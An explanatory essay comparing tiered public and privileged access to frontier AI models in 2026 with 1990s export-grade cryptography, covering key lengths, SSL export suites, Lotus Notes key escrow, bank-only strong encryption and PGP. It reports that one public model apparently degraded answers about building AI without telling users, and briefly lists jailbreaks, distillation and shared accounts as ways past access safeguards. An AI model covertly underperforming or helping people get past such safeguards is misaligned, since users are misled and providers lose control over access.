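# Public and privileged access to frontier AI models, and the lessons of export-grade cryptography

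## What access tiers are, and how a cipher or a model is weakened for one group

An access tier is a level of capability that a provider or government makes available to one group of users but not another. In the mid-1990s, the American company Netscape made two editions of its web browser. The US edition could encrypt traffic with 128-bit keys, but the international edition was limited to 40-bit keys because US export rules generally didn't allow mass-market software with longer keys to be sent abroad. Encryption weakened to satisfy those rules was called export-grade.

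In 2026 the AI company Anthropic divides access to one of its models in a similar way. Anyone can use Claude Fable, the public tier, but when a request looks like help with a cyberattack or with dangerous biology, a less capable model usually answers instead. Organizations that Anthropic has approved can use the same underlying model, with some of the restrictions lifted, under the name Claude Mythos. Mythos is a privileged tier, meaning one open only to approved people or organizations.

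The comparison is loose in one respect, because a short key lets other people read its user's mail, while a restricted model withholds help and usually leaves its user no more exposed than before. But a hospital's security team is in nearly the same position as the browser user abroad if it cannot use the best model to find flaws in its own software and an attacker has something as good.

### Keys and brute force

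Encryption uses a mathematical procedure called a cipher to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a secret number stored as a string of ones and zeros (bits), and the key length is the number of bits. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a good cipher to a well-made combination lock, where a burglar who can't hear or feel the mechanism has to try one combination after another. Trying a cipher's keys in this way is called a brute-force search. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so ten more bits make the search about a thousand times longer.

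A machine that tests one billion keys a second would take about 1,100 seconds to try all 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible 40-bit keys. Each additional bit in the key doubles that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | about 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | about 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

On average the right key turns up halfway through, which halves these times and changes little else.

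Real machines of the period were in this range or beyond it. Blaze and colleagues estimated that in late 1995 a programmable chip, which cost about $400 mounted on a card, would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at eight cents a key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a machine it had built for less than $250,000 to try 92 billion keys a second. According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, the machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take twelve seconds.

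Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, as Blaze and colleagues pointed out, so software makers had hardly any technical reason to offer both. A fixed limit on key length also provides less security over time. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, as they assumed, a cipher loses about one bit of effective strength in that time, and an eavesdropper who has recorded the traffic can wait until it becomes practical to break. They recommended keys of at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years.

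The ciphers described so far are symmetric, meaning that both sides hold the same key. A browser and a shop's website that have never been in contact must first agree on a key over a line that others can tap, and for that they use a public-key method such as RSA or Diffie-Hellman. RSA relies on a very large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the messages, as Scientific American explains. Attackers can factor the number much faster than by trying every candidate, and similar shortcuts exist for the problem behind Diffie-Hellman, so both systems need many more bits than symmetric ciphers do for the same protection. A 2025 draft of *Recommendation for Key Management*, from the US standards agency NIST, equates 128-bit strength with RSA and Diffie-Hellman keys of 3,072 bits, and 256-bit strength with keys of 15,360 bits. After a programmer factored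 an 862-bit RSA challenge number in September 2026, Cook's *New RSA number factored* equated a key of that size with a 74-bit symmetric key. Netscape's international edition used 512-bit RSA keys.

Better mathematics can also weaken a key, even if computers get no faster. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the internet's cryptography. The companies did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public.

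### Reaching a model through its provider

The exported browser was stored on the buyer's own disk with its encryption limit built in, so a buyer with enough skill could change the limit. Companies instead keep the parameters of their strongest AI models (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) on servers they control. People send requests through a web page, or programs send them through an API (an interface for software), and only the answers come back. The provider knows which account sent each request. It can inspect the request before the model processes it and the answer before the user receives it, keep records, and change the rules at any time.

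This arrangement was called structured access well before the present models. In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system instead of handing out the software. He reasoned that a model is both information, a file that people can copy and alter, and a tool that people can use. Anyone given the file gets both. Publishing only selected information doesn't solve the problem, because a recipient knows either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. A hosted service can let people use the model without giving them the file, and can allow some uses but not others.

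Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may do what with the system, and he already included tiers for different types of user, along with monitoring and limits on the number of queries. Modification and reproduction controls stop a user from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building another like it. His main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. OpenAI's view of which uses are acceptable has changed since then. At the time, it wanted to keep outside developers from building an open-ended chatbot on the model, though one that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable, but before the end of 2022 it had released an open-ended chatbot itself, ChatGPT.

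He also addressed the objection that structured access centralizes power in the hands of developers. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release gives users the freedom to use a technology as they like rather than a say in how everyone else uses it. His answer seems right, but it depends on somebody building the wider system of rules, and a company can launch a hosted service long before anyone does.

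### Ways to give a user less

The bluntest way to limit what a group can do with a model is to withhold it from them. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first of what it calls its Mythos-class models, only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. People outside such a group have no restricted version to probe for gaps, but they also can't use the model for harmless purposes, which make up most of a general-purpose model's uses.

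Refusal is a narrower restriction because it blocks only certain subjects and leaves the model's full ability available for everything else. The provider runs a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests or answers, alongside the main model and lets it stop the response. Classifiers can miss risky material or block legitimate work, and a provider that wants to miss very little has to accept that it will also block some legitimate work.

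With fallback, the same kind of classifier passes the flagged request to a less capable model. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on its outputs to copy its abilities) went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Biologists would have encountered it more often than that average suggests, because at launch the company had arranged for most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back.

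A developer can also train the model to decline. This requires no outside filter, but the model usually keeps the underlying ability, and a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, may bring it out. Shevlane considered a more thorough version, in which training is designed so that the model never learns the dangerous skill. Doing this precisely is hard. His rudimentary example was GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI at first published only the smaller versions, which were worse at nearly everything. Training is also awkward for tiers because it shapes the model for every customer, whereas a provider can switch a classifier off for one account and leave it on for another. That is probably a large part of why Fable and Mythos can share one underlying model.

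The last way to weaken a model is to have it give worse answers without telling the user. Fable 5 "degrades its responses" to prompts about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a post on drkpxl's personal blog and so a weaker source, users at first got no notice of this, and Anthropic changed it to a visible fallback after protests. A user who is refused can look for help elsewhere, but one who unknowingly gets a worse answer may trust it or blame their own idea. The export browser was closer to this than to a refusal, because pages loaded as usual and the traffic was encrypted, but only weakly.

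### Reasons for having tiers

Companies usually cite safety as the reason for restricting access. The same request can be useful from a security professional and dangerous from a criminal, and a provider that cannot tell them apart may restrict both. OpenAI cited safety in September 2026, when it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company would release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

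Professionals can regain some of the capabilities that safeguards block by joining a trusted access program. The provider checks who they are and what they want the model for, and lifts some safeguards if satisfied. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes two such programs that the company had by November 2026, one for security teams and one for life sciences researchers.

Some tiers are commercial and don't depend on whether a user is dangerous, though they shut out people who cannot pay as effectively as a safety restriction would. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens, and customers who pay double get answers up to two and a half times as fast. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough computing capacity.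 Enterprise customers can also get different data terms. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, but its arrangement for large customers runs the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems.

A state can also impose a tier. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, recounts that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid the difficulty of complying. This is the AI case closest to the export cipher, because the government imposed the restriction and based it on nationality.

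Developers also have their own access to models, which gets less attention because it involves no product. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models that no customer could buy. In a smaller example, Anthropic said in the Fable 5 launch announcement that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. On that day, the public version was sending most biology questions to Opus 4.8, and outside biologists were still waiting for their access program to open.

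In practice, safety and commercial reasons for restricting access overlap. Anthropic says it blocks distillation because a copied model could circulate without safeguards. That concern is real, but the block also protects the company from competitors, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each motive matters. Whatever the motive, a restriction can have effects the developer didn't intend. In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, an analysis for the Japanese research firm Daiwa Institute of Research, Tanabe (2026) called restricted access a rational way for developers to manage risk but warned that it may still open gaps in capability and competitiveness between those who have access and those who don't.

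### Four questions to ask of any tier

Since the stated reason for a tier settles so little, it helps to ask first who sets it. The US government set the tier for export ciphers. Anthropic mainly sets it for Fable and Mythos, though it consults the government on some decisions, and in June 2026 the government overruled it. RUSI would also ask whether the criteria are public and what recourse an excluded user has. It contrasts the European Union, where published law sets out the AI Office's powers to examine models, with a US executive order of June 2026 that relies on a classified threshold.

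Tiers also differ in how easily users can see which one they are in. A user who is shown a notice of fallback finds out when it matters, but hardly anyone finds out from a sentence deep in a technical document or from a key length, which most people never look up.

People outside the approved group can also get restricted capabilities, and how they do so depends on what the provider has handed over. Strong encryption software is a file, so one person can copy it across a border. With a hosted model, they can use a jailbreak, distillation, or the account of an approved customer who shares it. Even if none of this happens, the tier fails if another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities, because anyone can download and run its parameters.

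The fourth question is who is harmed when a tier fails. If someone breaks a weak cipher, the harm falls on the people whose messages it protected, few of whom chose it. If someone gets past a model's safeguards and uses it in an attack, the victims may never have used the model. A tier can also fail by being too strict, which harms security researchers or biologists who get worse answers to ordinary questions.

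## Export-grade software in the 1990s: browsers, Lotus Notes and the exception for banks

The 40-bit limit in Netscape's international browser came from arms-export law. The US Munitions List, which names military goods that need State Department approval for export, also covered encryption. Until 1983 every such export needed its own license, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Individual licensing poorly suited software sold in shops to the general public. American software firms made more than half their sales to foreign customers, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), and they wanted faster approval for their products.

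### The 40-bit arrangement of 1992

In July 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Under the agreement, mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's lighter export controls if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. The government would then review each product once instead of requiring separate licenses for sales abroad.

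The National Research Council lists several conditions that the State Department attached. If the software used RSA to agree on a key, the RSA key could have at most 512 bits. A program could not run both ciphers over the same data, presumably because that would have made the search for the key longer. The software could not let users change the cipher or the key length. To check the software, the department sent the company test data and a key, and the company had to return the correct encrypted result. Officials had published these conditions in a department newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

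The 512-bit limit on RSA keys gave eavesdroppers a second way to decrypt traffic. An eavesdropper who factors an RSA key can recover every session key that browsers have sent under it, without searching for each 40-bit key separately.

The council's committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise. Many people outside government thought the NSA would only allow the export of encryption it could break. In *NSA allows encryption*, a news report on the agreement, Garfinkel quoted the security expert Eugene Spafford making a version of this argument, and a policy analyst who warned of "a false sense of security". The government's own standard cipher, DES, had a 56-bit key, and the State Department still refused to allow its export in mass-market software.

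Products made specifically for banking could use keys of any length. Foreign branches of American companies could usually get a license for stronger encryption too, but this practice was unwritten, and sellers often couldn't tell in advance whether a customer qualified. The committee heard of a multinational with customer-support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the practice did not easily cover it.

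### The government's case

President Clinton gave the official reasons for restricting encryption exports in *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), a memorandum to senior officials. He wrote that encryption used abroad could "jeopardize our foreign policy and national security interests", and that international criminal organizations could use it in ways that threatened the safety of people in the United States and elsewhere. He also acknowledged that people increasingly relied on encryption for legitimate privacy and that the market for it mattered to the American economy.

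Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their agencies' ability to read foreign communications would shrink in the long run whatever they did. The export controls were meant to delay this. Licensing also required companies to show their products to the government before exporting them, so officials learned in detail how commercial encryption worked and could influence what companies sold.

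Some evidence suggested that the delay was real. Defenders of the controls pointed out that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted. Even an opponent, Kaufman (1996), called the controls a success by one important measure, because no encryption had come into mass use worldwide. Kaufman was writing in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, a technical paper from the makers of the office software Lotus Notes.

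The committee was more careful about cause and effect. Hardly anyone in the United States used encryption either, so lack of interest probably explained part of the low use abroad. The major powers also built their own ciphers, which American export rules could not restrict. The government's case was therefore strongest for targets who bought ordinary American software, but many law-abiding people bought the same software.

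### Two strengths in one protocol

Netscape's browser encrypted web traffic with a protocol called SSL, and the two tiers were part of the protocol. A connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser sends the server a list of the cipher suites it supports, in order of preference. Each suite specifies how to agree on a key and which cipher to use afterwards. The server picks one, or ends the connection if none is acceptable.

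*The SSL Protocol Version 3.0* (Freier, 2011), a specification published for the historical record long after the protocol was released, lists 31 cipher suites, nine of which have EXPORT in their names. For example, SSL_RSA_EXPORT_WITH_RC4_40_MD5 means RSA key exchange at export strength, RC4 encryption with 40 secret bits, and the MD5 function to detect tampering. The US edition of the browser could offer strong suites, while the international edition could offer only export ones. A shop in Ohio that wanted customers in France therefore had to run a server that accepted weak suites, and in 2015 researchers found attacks on servers that still accepted them.

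The protocol also had to work within the 512-bit limit. A server might well have a longer RSA key in its certificate, the signed file that proves its identity to a browser. If so, the server created a temporary 512-bit key for the exchange and signed it with the longer key. The browser used the longer key to verify the server's identity but encrypted the secret with the temporary one.

McKay (1997) gives a different account in *Fortify for Netscape*, the documentation for a browser add-on. He wrote that the export browser accepted 1,024-bit keys from servers, and that the 512-bit limit applied only to keys the browser generated itself. The two accounts can be reconciled if the long keys he saw were used only to sign short ones. But he thought the limit did not directly affect a connection's strength, and the specification suggests that it did.

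An export key looked as long as a key in the US edition. In Mozilla's worked example of an SSL connection, RC4 runs with a 128-bit key derived from 40 secret bits. The software mixed those 40 bits with random data that the two sides had already exchanged unencrypted. This stopped an attacker from preparing one table of results in advance and using it against everybody, but it did not lengthen the search for a single key.

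### Breaking 40-bit keys in public

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French computer science institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt a message protected by Netscape's export-strength encryption. The message was an order form with a made-up name and address. The National Research Council reports that he used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions, and found the key in eight days, after searching a little more than half of the possibilities. Doligez observed that many people had access to as much computing power, and concluded that the exportable protocol could not resist attacks by amateurs.

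In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer, also in eight days. The machine tested more than 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every possible key. A year later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of university workstations to find a 40-bit key within hours in an RSA Data Security contest.

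None of this should have surprised the people who had negotiated the limit. Garfinkel had quoted an executive at the computer maker NeXT who said that a few hundred of its workstations could decrypt such a message in a day. Each break recovered the key to only one session, so a thief who wanted credit card numbers would hardly have tied up 120 workstations for a week to get one. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a cheap programmable chip could recover keys for eight cents each, which was more worrying because at that price a thief could afford to read other people's orders in bulk.

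In January 1996, a report by Blaze and colleagues, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, whose names are in Diffie-Hellman and RSA, recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time and 90 bits for data that needed it for twenty years. Critics of the export rules later quoted the 75-bit recommendation. A 75-bit key takes about 34 billion times as long to find by search as a 40-bit export key.

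The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, had hired the authors, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), and the report apparently came out of a one-day meeting in Chicago. Software companies stood to gain from looser rules, but the report's argument rests on chip prices and search speeds, which anyone could check, and the breaks supported the same conclusion.

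### Lotus Notes and the divided key

Lotus Notes, a program that companies used for email and shared documents, had the same problem as Netscape. Its makers sold North American and International editions, and connections between the two used the longest key that both supported. By 1996 a 40-bit key was too weak to offer to a corporate customer. *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996) reports that Ray Ozzie, president of Notes developer Iris Associates, told a security conference on January 17 that the new release had a way around this problem.

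The International edition now encrypted data with a 64-bit key, as the North American edition did. But it also encrypted 24 of those bits with an RSA public key supplied by the US government and attached the result to the data. Only the holder of the matching private key could decrypt those 24 bits. The makers' paper mentions only the US government, but a description of Notes that Cordian (1998) quoted on a mailing list identifies the holder as the NSA.

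The NSA could decrypt 24 of the key's 64 bits, so it had to search only the remaining 40. Anyone else who intercepted a message had to search all 64, which meant 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many possible keys. At a billion keys a second, trying them all would take an outsider about 585 years and the NSA about 18 minutes.

Iris had to stop customers from deleting the attached field. Kaufman admitted that software alone cannot completely prevent tampering, so the designers settled for a check that customers could defeat only by altering the program at both ends. The receiving copy of Notes could not decrypt the field, but once it had the full key, it could encrypt the same 24 bits again with the government's public key and compare the results. If the field was missing or wrong, Notes did not decrypt the message.

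The scheme comes close to confirming the theory that exportable meant breakable by the NSA. A 64-bit key was far over the limit, but the government accepted it once it had to search only 40 bits itself. The limit had no other obvious purpose. Customers were still better off than with a plain 40-bit key, because anyone without the private key had to search all 64 bits.

Edwards (1996), in *Lotus key breaking?*, passed on a newsletter's objection that the government public key built into every copy of the International edition of Lotus Notes was a single point of failure. Anyone who stole or broke the matching private key could cut every International customer's protection to 40 bits at once, and the customers would have had no way of knowing. Edwards asked how long the key was, and whether it was time to restart the volunteers' key-cracking network.

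### The 1996 order and the offer of 56 bits

On November 15, 1996, Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. On paper this was a large concession, because Commerce normally had to consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent product, and exporters could challenge its decisions in court. Exporters could count on neither at the State Department.

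The executive order took back much of this for encryption. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, determined that exports could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and that the facts about foreign availability could not go before the public or a judge without exposing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could consider foreign availability but did not have to act on it. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on the bodies that reviewed export licenses, which gave law enforcement a role in deciding what companies could sell abroad. Under the accompanying memorandum, putting encryption software on an internet site that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, unless the person took adequate precautions against transfers abroad.

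The detailed rule followed on December 30 in the Federal Register (1996). It kept the old 40-bit and 512-bit limits for the fastest approvals, now promised within seven working days. It also introduced a two-year period in which a company could export 56-bit encryption if it committed to developing or selling products with key recovery. Key recovery means that somebody keeps a means of decrypting the data and gives it to the government on a lawful request. The department would check the company's progress every six months before renewing the permission.

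Under the key recovery rules, officials with legal authority had to be able to get a user's key without the user's cooperation or knowledge, and the agent holding it had to hand it over within two hours. The Federal Register notice presents all this as a way to let electronic commerce grow while protecting public safety.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, saw a global surveillance system without privacy safeguards. It also objected, in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), that international communications would stay vulnerable as long as the dominant American suppliers had to follow the export rules. The second objection seems to me harder to answer, because a French company and its American supplier could both obey every rule and still have a connection that a student could break.

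### Strong encryption for approved banks

The export rules had made an exception for banks from early on. The National Research Council explains that national security officials thought the world's financial system was worth protecting with strong encryption, and that banks were the main customers for strong encryption when the exception was made. But the exception covered only products built solely for banking. A web browser can encrypt anything, so it didn't qualify, and a bank whose foreign customers used ordinary browsers was limited to 40-bit keys.

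In June 1997 the Commerce Department let browser makers export strong encryption for online banking. Microsoft (1997) announced a license to provide 128-bit encryption between banks and their customers in both the domestic and export versions of its internet products. On the same day, Netscape (1997) announced permission to export its Communicator software with 128-bit encryption and to sell matching server software to certified banks. Microsoft called its version Server Gated Crypto, and similar arrangements became known as Server-Gated Cryptography. The exported browser already contained the strong ciphers, but it used them only when connecting to a server with a special certificate.

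Netscape's engineers described their version in a patent, Weinstein, Weinstein and Elgamal (2000), in *SSL step-up*. It had to work around the order of events in SSL, because a browser sends its list of ciphers before it has seen the server's certificate and so can't yet know whether it is talking to a bank. The steps were these:

1. The browser offers only export ciphers, and the two sides set up a weak connection.
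2. The browser examines the certificate. It looks for a special mark of approval, and checks that the certificate traces back to an issuer on a list built into the browser.
3. If both checks succeed, the browser starts a second handshake on the same connection and this time offers the strong ciphers as well.
4. Only then does it send any of the customer's data. If the checks fail, the data goes out under the export cipher.

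The customer could not edit the list of issuers, because it was supposed to contain only companies that the government had approved. VeriSign, a certificate seller, was to issue the special certificates for Netscape. Issuers signed contracts promising to give these certificates only to authorized users such as financial institutions, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography*. The government therefore chose who qualified, a private company did the checking, and the browser enforced the result on the customer's computer.

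The exception for banks is the 1990s arrangement most like Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, because everyone received the same underlying product and approval removed a restriction. But the approval applied to the bank rather than the user. A customer in Mexico got 128-bit encryption on an approved bank's website and lost it on moving to a site without approval. A doctor or journalist could not apply for it on the grounds that their data was equally sensitive.

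It is unclear how quickly banks began to use it. In September 1997 Microsoft (1997) said that more than 20 leading international banks would adopt its system, and American Banker's *On-Line Banking* reported that Netscape had been quicker to support actual transactions. A month later McKay wrote that he had seen no announcement that any bank had received approval for Netscape's version.

By then a seller abroad could offer several strengths of encryption, depending on the customer and on what the seller had promised the government:

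| Product sold abroad | Bits an outsider must search | Bits the US government must search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mass-market software | 40 | 40 |
| Lotus Notes, International edition | 64 | 40 |
| Software from a company committed to key recovery | 56 | 56 |
| Browser connected to an approved bank | 128 | 128 |

Only the bank connection met the 75-bit minimum that Blaze and colleagues had recommended.

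In 1998 the administration retreated from the key recovery plan and relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally, and for stronger encryption sold to insurance companies and the subsidiaries of American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. A rule that the US Department of Commerce issued that December let companies export 56-bit products to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had broken a 56-bit key. The administration lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000.

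## How strong encryption spread despite the controls

While exported browsers were limited to 40-bit keys, anyone abroad with an internet connection could get much stronger encryption for free. Some of it had leaked out of the United States, and a growing share was developed in other countries.

### PGP, as a file and as a book

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, finished an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he gave it to two friends to distribute. One posted it on Peacenet, an internet service open to political activists worldwide. The other posted it on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and marked the posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The mark was only advisory and had little effect, though Zimmermann had thought it controlled where the posting went.

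Volunteers around the world helped with PGP 2.0, which came out in September 1992 in about ten languages and used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. US Customs soon took an interest, and Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation under arms-export law. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) writes that he wanted PGP to spread everywhere but couldn't say so during the investigation, because that would have helped a prosecutor prove intent.

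The prosecutor closed the case in January 1996 with a letter that Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), published in *News Release*. The government also declined to prosecute anyone else over the Usenet posting, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The government gave no reason, and no court ever ruled on whether Zimmermann had exported anything.

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, suspect that the publication of PGP's source code as a book contributed to this. MIT Press had printed the source code, the form of a program that people write and read, in a typeface that scanners could easily recognize. The government did not challenge the publisher's implied claim that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the book. According to a 1995 posting from the University of Bremen, *Reconstructing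 PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book*, the foreword warned of possible export restrictions, but international book distributors ignored the warning.

Activists repeated this on a larger scale in 1997. They bought the source code of PGP 5 as 12 printed volumes, about 6,000 pages, and took them to Norway to scan, as The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work, according to a project description quoted in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). A team corrected the last pages at a Dutch hacker festival, and the finished code appeared on a University of Oslo website that August.

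Yet a copy of the American download was on a server in the Netherlands before the scanning was finished. In their thousand hours of work, the volunteers produced a version that people could use without worrying about how it had left the United States. That probably mattered more to companies than to individuals.

### Software written or repaired abroad

In 1995 two programmers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, released SSLeay, a free implementation of Netscape's SSL protocol. Hudson writes in *SSLeay and SSLapps FAQ* that Young wrote it from scratch using only public documentation of the protocols. The published description was enough for a capable programmer, so nobody had to take American software across a border. Robert Morris Sr., a retired NSA official, later told Zimmermann that the agency had been particularly worried about this kind of spread from PGP, because its source code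 could teach many people to write strong encryption themselves.

SSLeay was a library, a set of ready-made parts for other programs, so it was used more widely than its name was known. Website operators used it with Apache, a free web server, to run secure sites, according to OpenSSL (2018), whose own software succeeded SSLeay in December 1998. American companies also turned to developers abroad. C2Net, a Californian firm that sold a secure web server built on SSLeay, had a team overseas develop its encryption. RSA Data Security, whose ciphers the 40-bit agreement of 1992 had favored, opened a Brisbane office built around Young and Hudson. A Wired report excerpted in Linux Today's *Down Under and Out of Reach* said one of the office's purposes was to avoid the US export restrictions.

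The rules restricted Americans who wanted to give encryption away. LinuxSecurity's *A Short History of the GNU Privacy Guard* explains that the GNU project, an American free-software effort, could not have Americans write a replacement for PGP, even if they worked abroad, so European programmers wrote it.

Users could also enable strong encryption in exported software themselves. Netscape had built 128-bit encryption into export editions of its browser, but only for connections to approved banks. Fortify, an add-on that McKay documented in October 1997, enabled it for every suitable website. When a new release came out in February 1998, the journalist McCullagh (1998) wrote in *Fortification* that Netscape's design had made the NSA look "just a little bit foolish".

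A browser with strong encryption was useful only if the website supported it too. American sites could run domestic server software, and foreign ones could run Apache with SSLeay. By early 1998, a customer in France and a shop in Germany could have a 128-bit connection without a license from the US government, provided that both had made some effort to set it up.

### Counting foreign products

Diffie and Landau point out that the munitions law took no account of whether a product was available abroad, and Clinton's 1996 order let the Commerce Department disregard foreign availability for encryption. This gave companies a reason to document foreign suppliers, so they could argue that buyers would simply get the same encryption elsewhere. People have since made the same argument about foreign and open AI models.

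Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began keeping a list of foreign encryption products in April 1993, and its president took the results to Congress. By December 1997 the list had 656 products from 29 countries. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), at George Washington University and a security company, updated it in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, led by Britain with 139 and Germany with 104. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES.

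An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the survey. The researchers found most of the new products by searching the web, and they counted products rather than users. An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which they summarize, found that American software still dominated world markets in 1996 and that some foreign products were weaker than labeled. Hoffman and colleagues, however, judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average.

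Their most telling evidence is a presidential advisory committee's example of Brokat, a German firm that broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By September 1998 Brokat had half of the European internet banking market, though it had hardly existed four years earlier. The example shows customers choosing a foreign supplier because of the controls.

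During the debate over whether American companies should have to build in access for the police, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They found 865 products, 546 of them from 54 countries outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source, so anyone could read and reuse their code. Very few products from the 1999 survey were still on the list.

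Schneier and colleagues write that the 1999 survey showed the controls "did nothing" to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. A count of products can't show this, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. There might even have been fewer, since Hoffman and colleagues found foreign companies using the controls as a selling point, advertising that American products came with red tape and weakened encryption. The 2016 survey found fewer foreign products than the 1999 one, although most of the controls were gone by then. The number of products is also a poor measure of use, because a library like SSLeay counts at most once, however many programs contain it.

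### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is hard to reverse. He thought the distinction absurd. To show why, he wrote Snuffle, a method that turns a hash function into a cipher, with source code that fills less than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a license to publish the code, a set of instructions in English, and even the academic paper describing it. He sued in February 1995, and a few months later the department said that the paper had never needed a license.

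Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech. In December, she ruled that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. After President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, she struck down the new rules too, though they stayed in force while the government appealed.

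The Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. They rejected the government's argument that code loses the protection it would otherwise have as speech because it can make a computer do something. They objected above all to the licensing process. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, no deadline applied once a case went to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

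Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption source code was mainly a tool, which most people want to run and very few want to read. He thought the exemption for printed code showed that the rules were aimed at what the code did. The exemption seems to weaken his argument at least as much as it supports it, because the PGP volunteers had already turned a book into a working program. The government had noticed this problem and reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan.

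The majority took no position on whether the Constitution protects object code, the ready-to-run form in which companies ship software such as browsers, so its reasoning would have helped researchers much more than Netscape. On September 30, 1999, less than five months after the ruling, the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Judge Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement. She relied on government assurances, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), and did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional.

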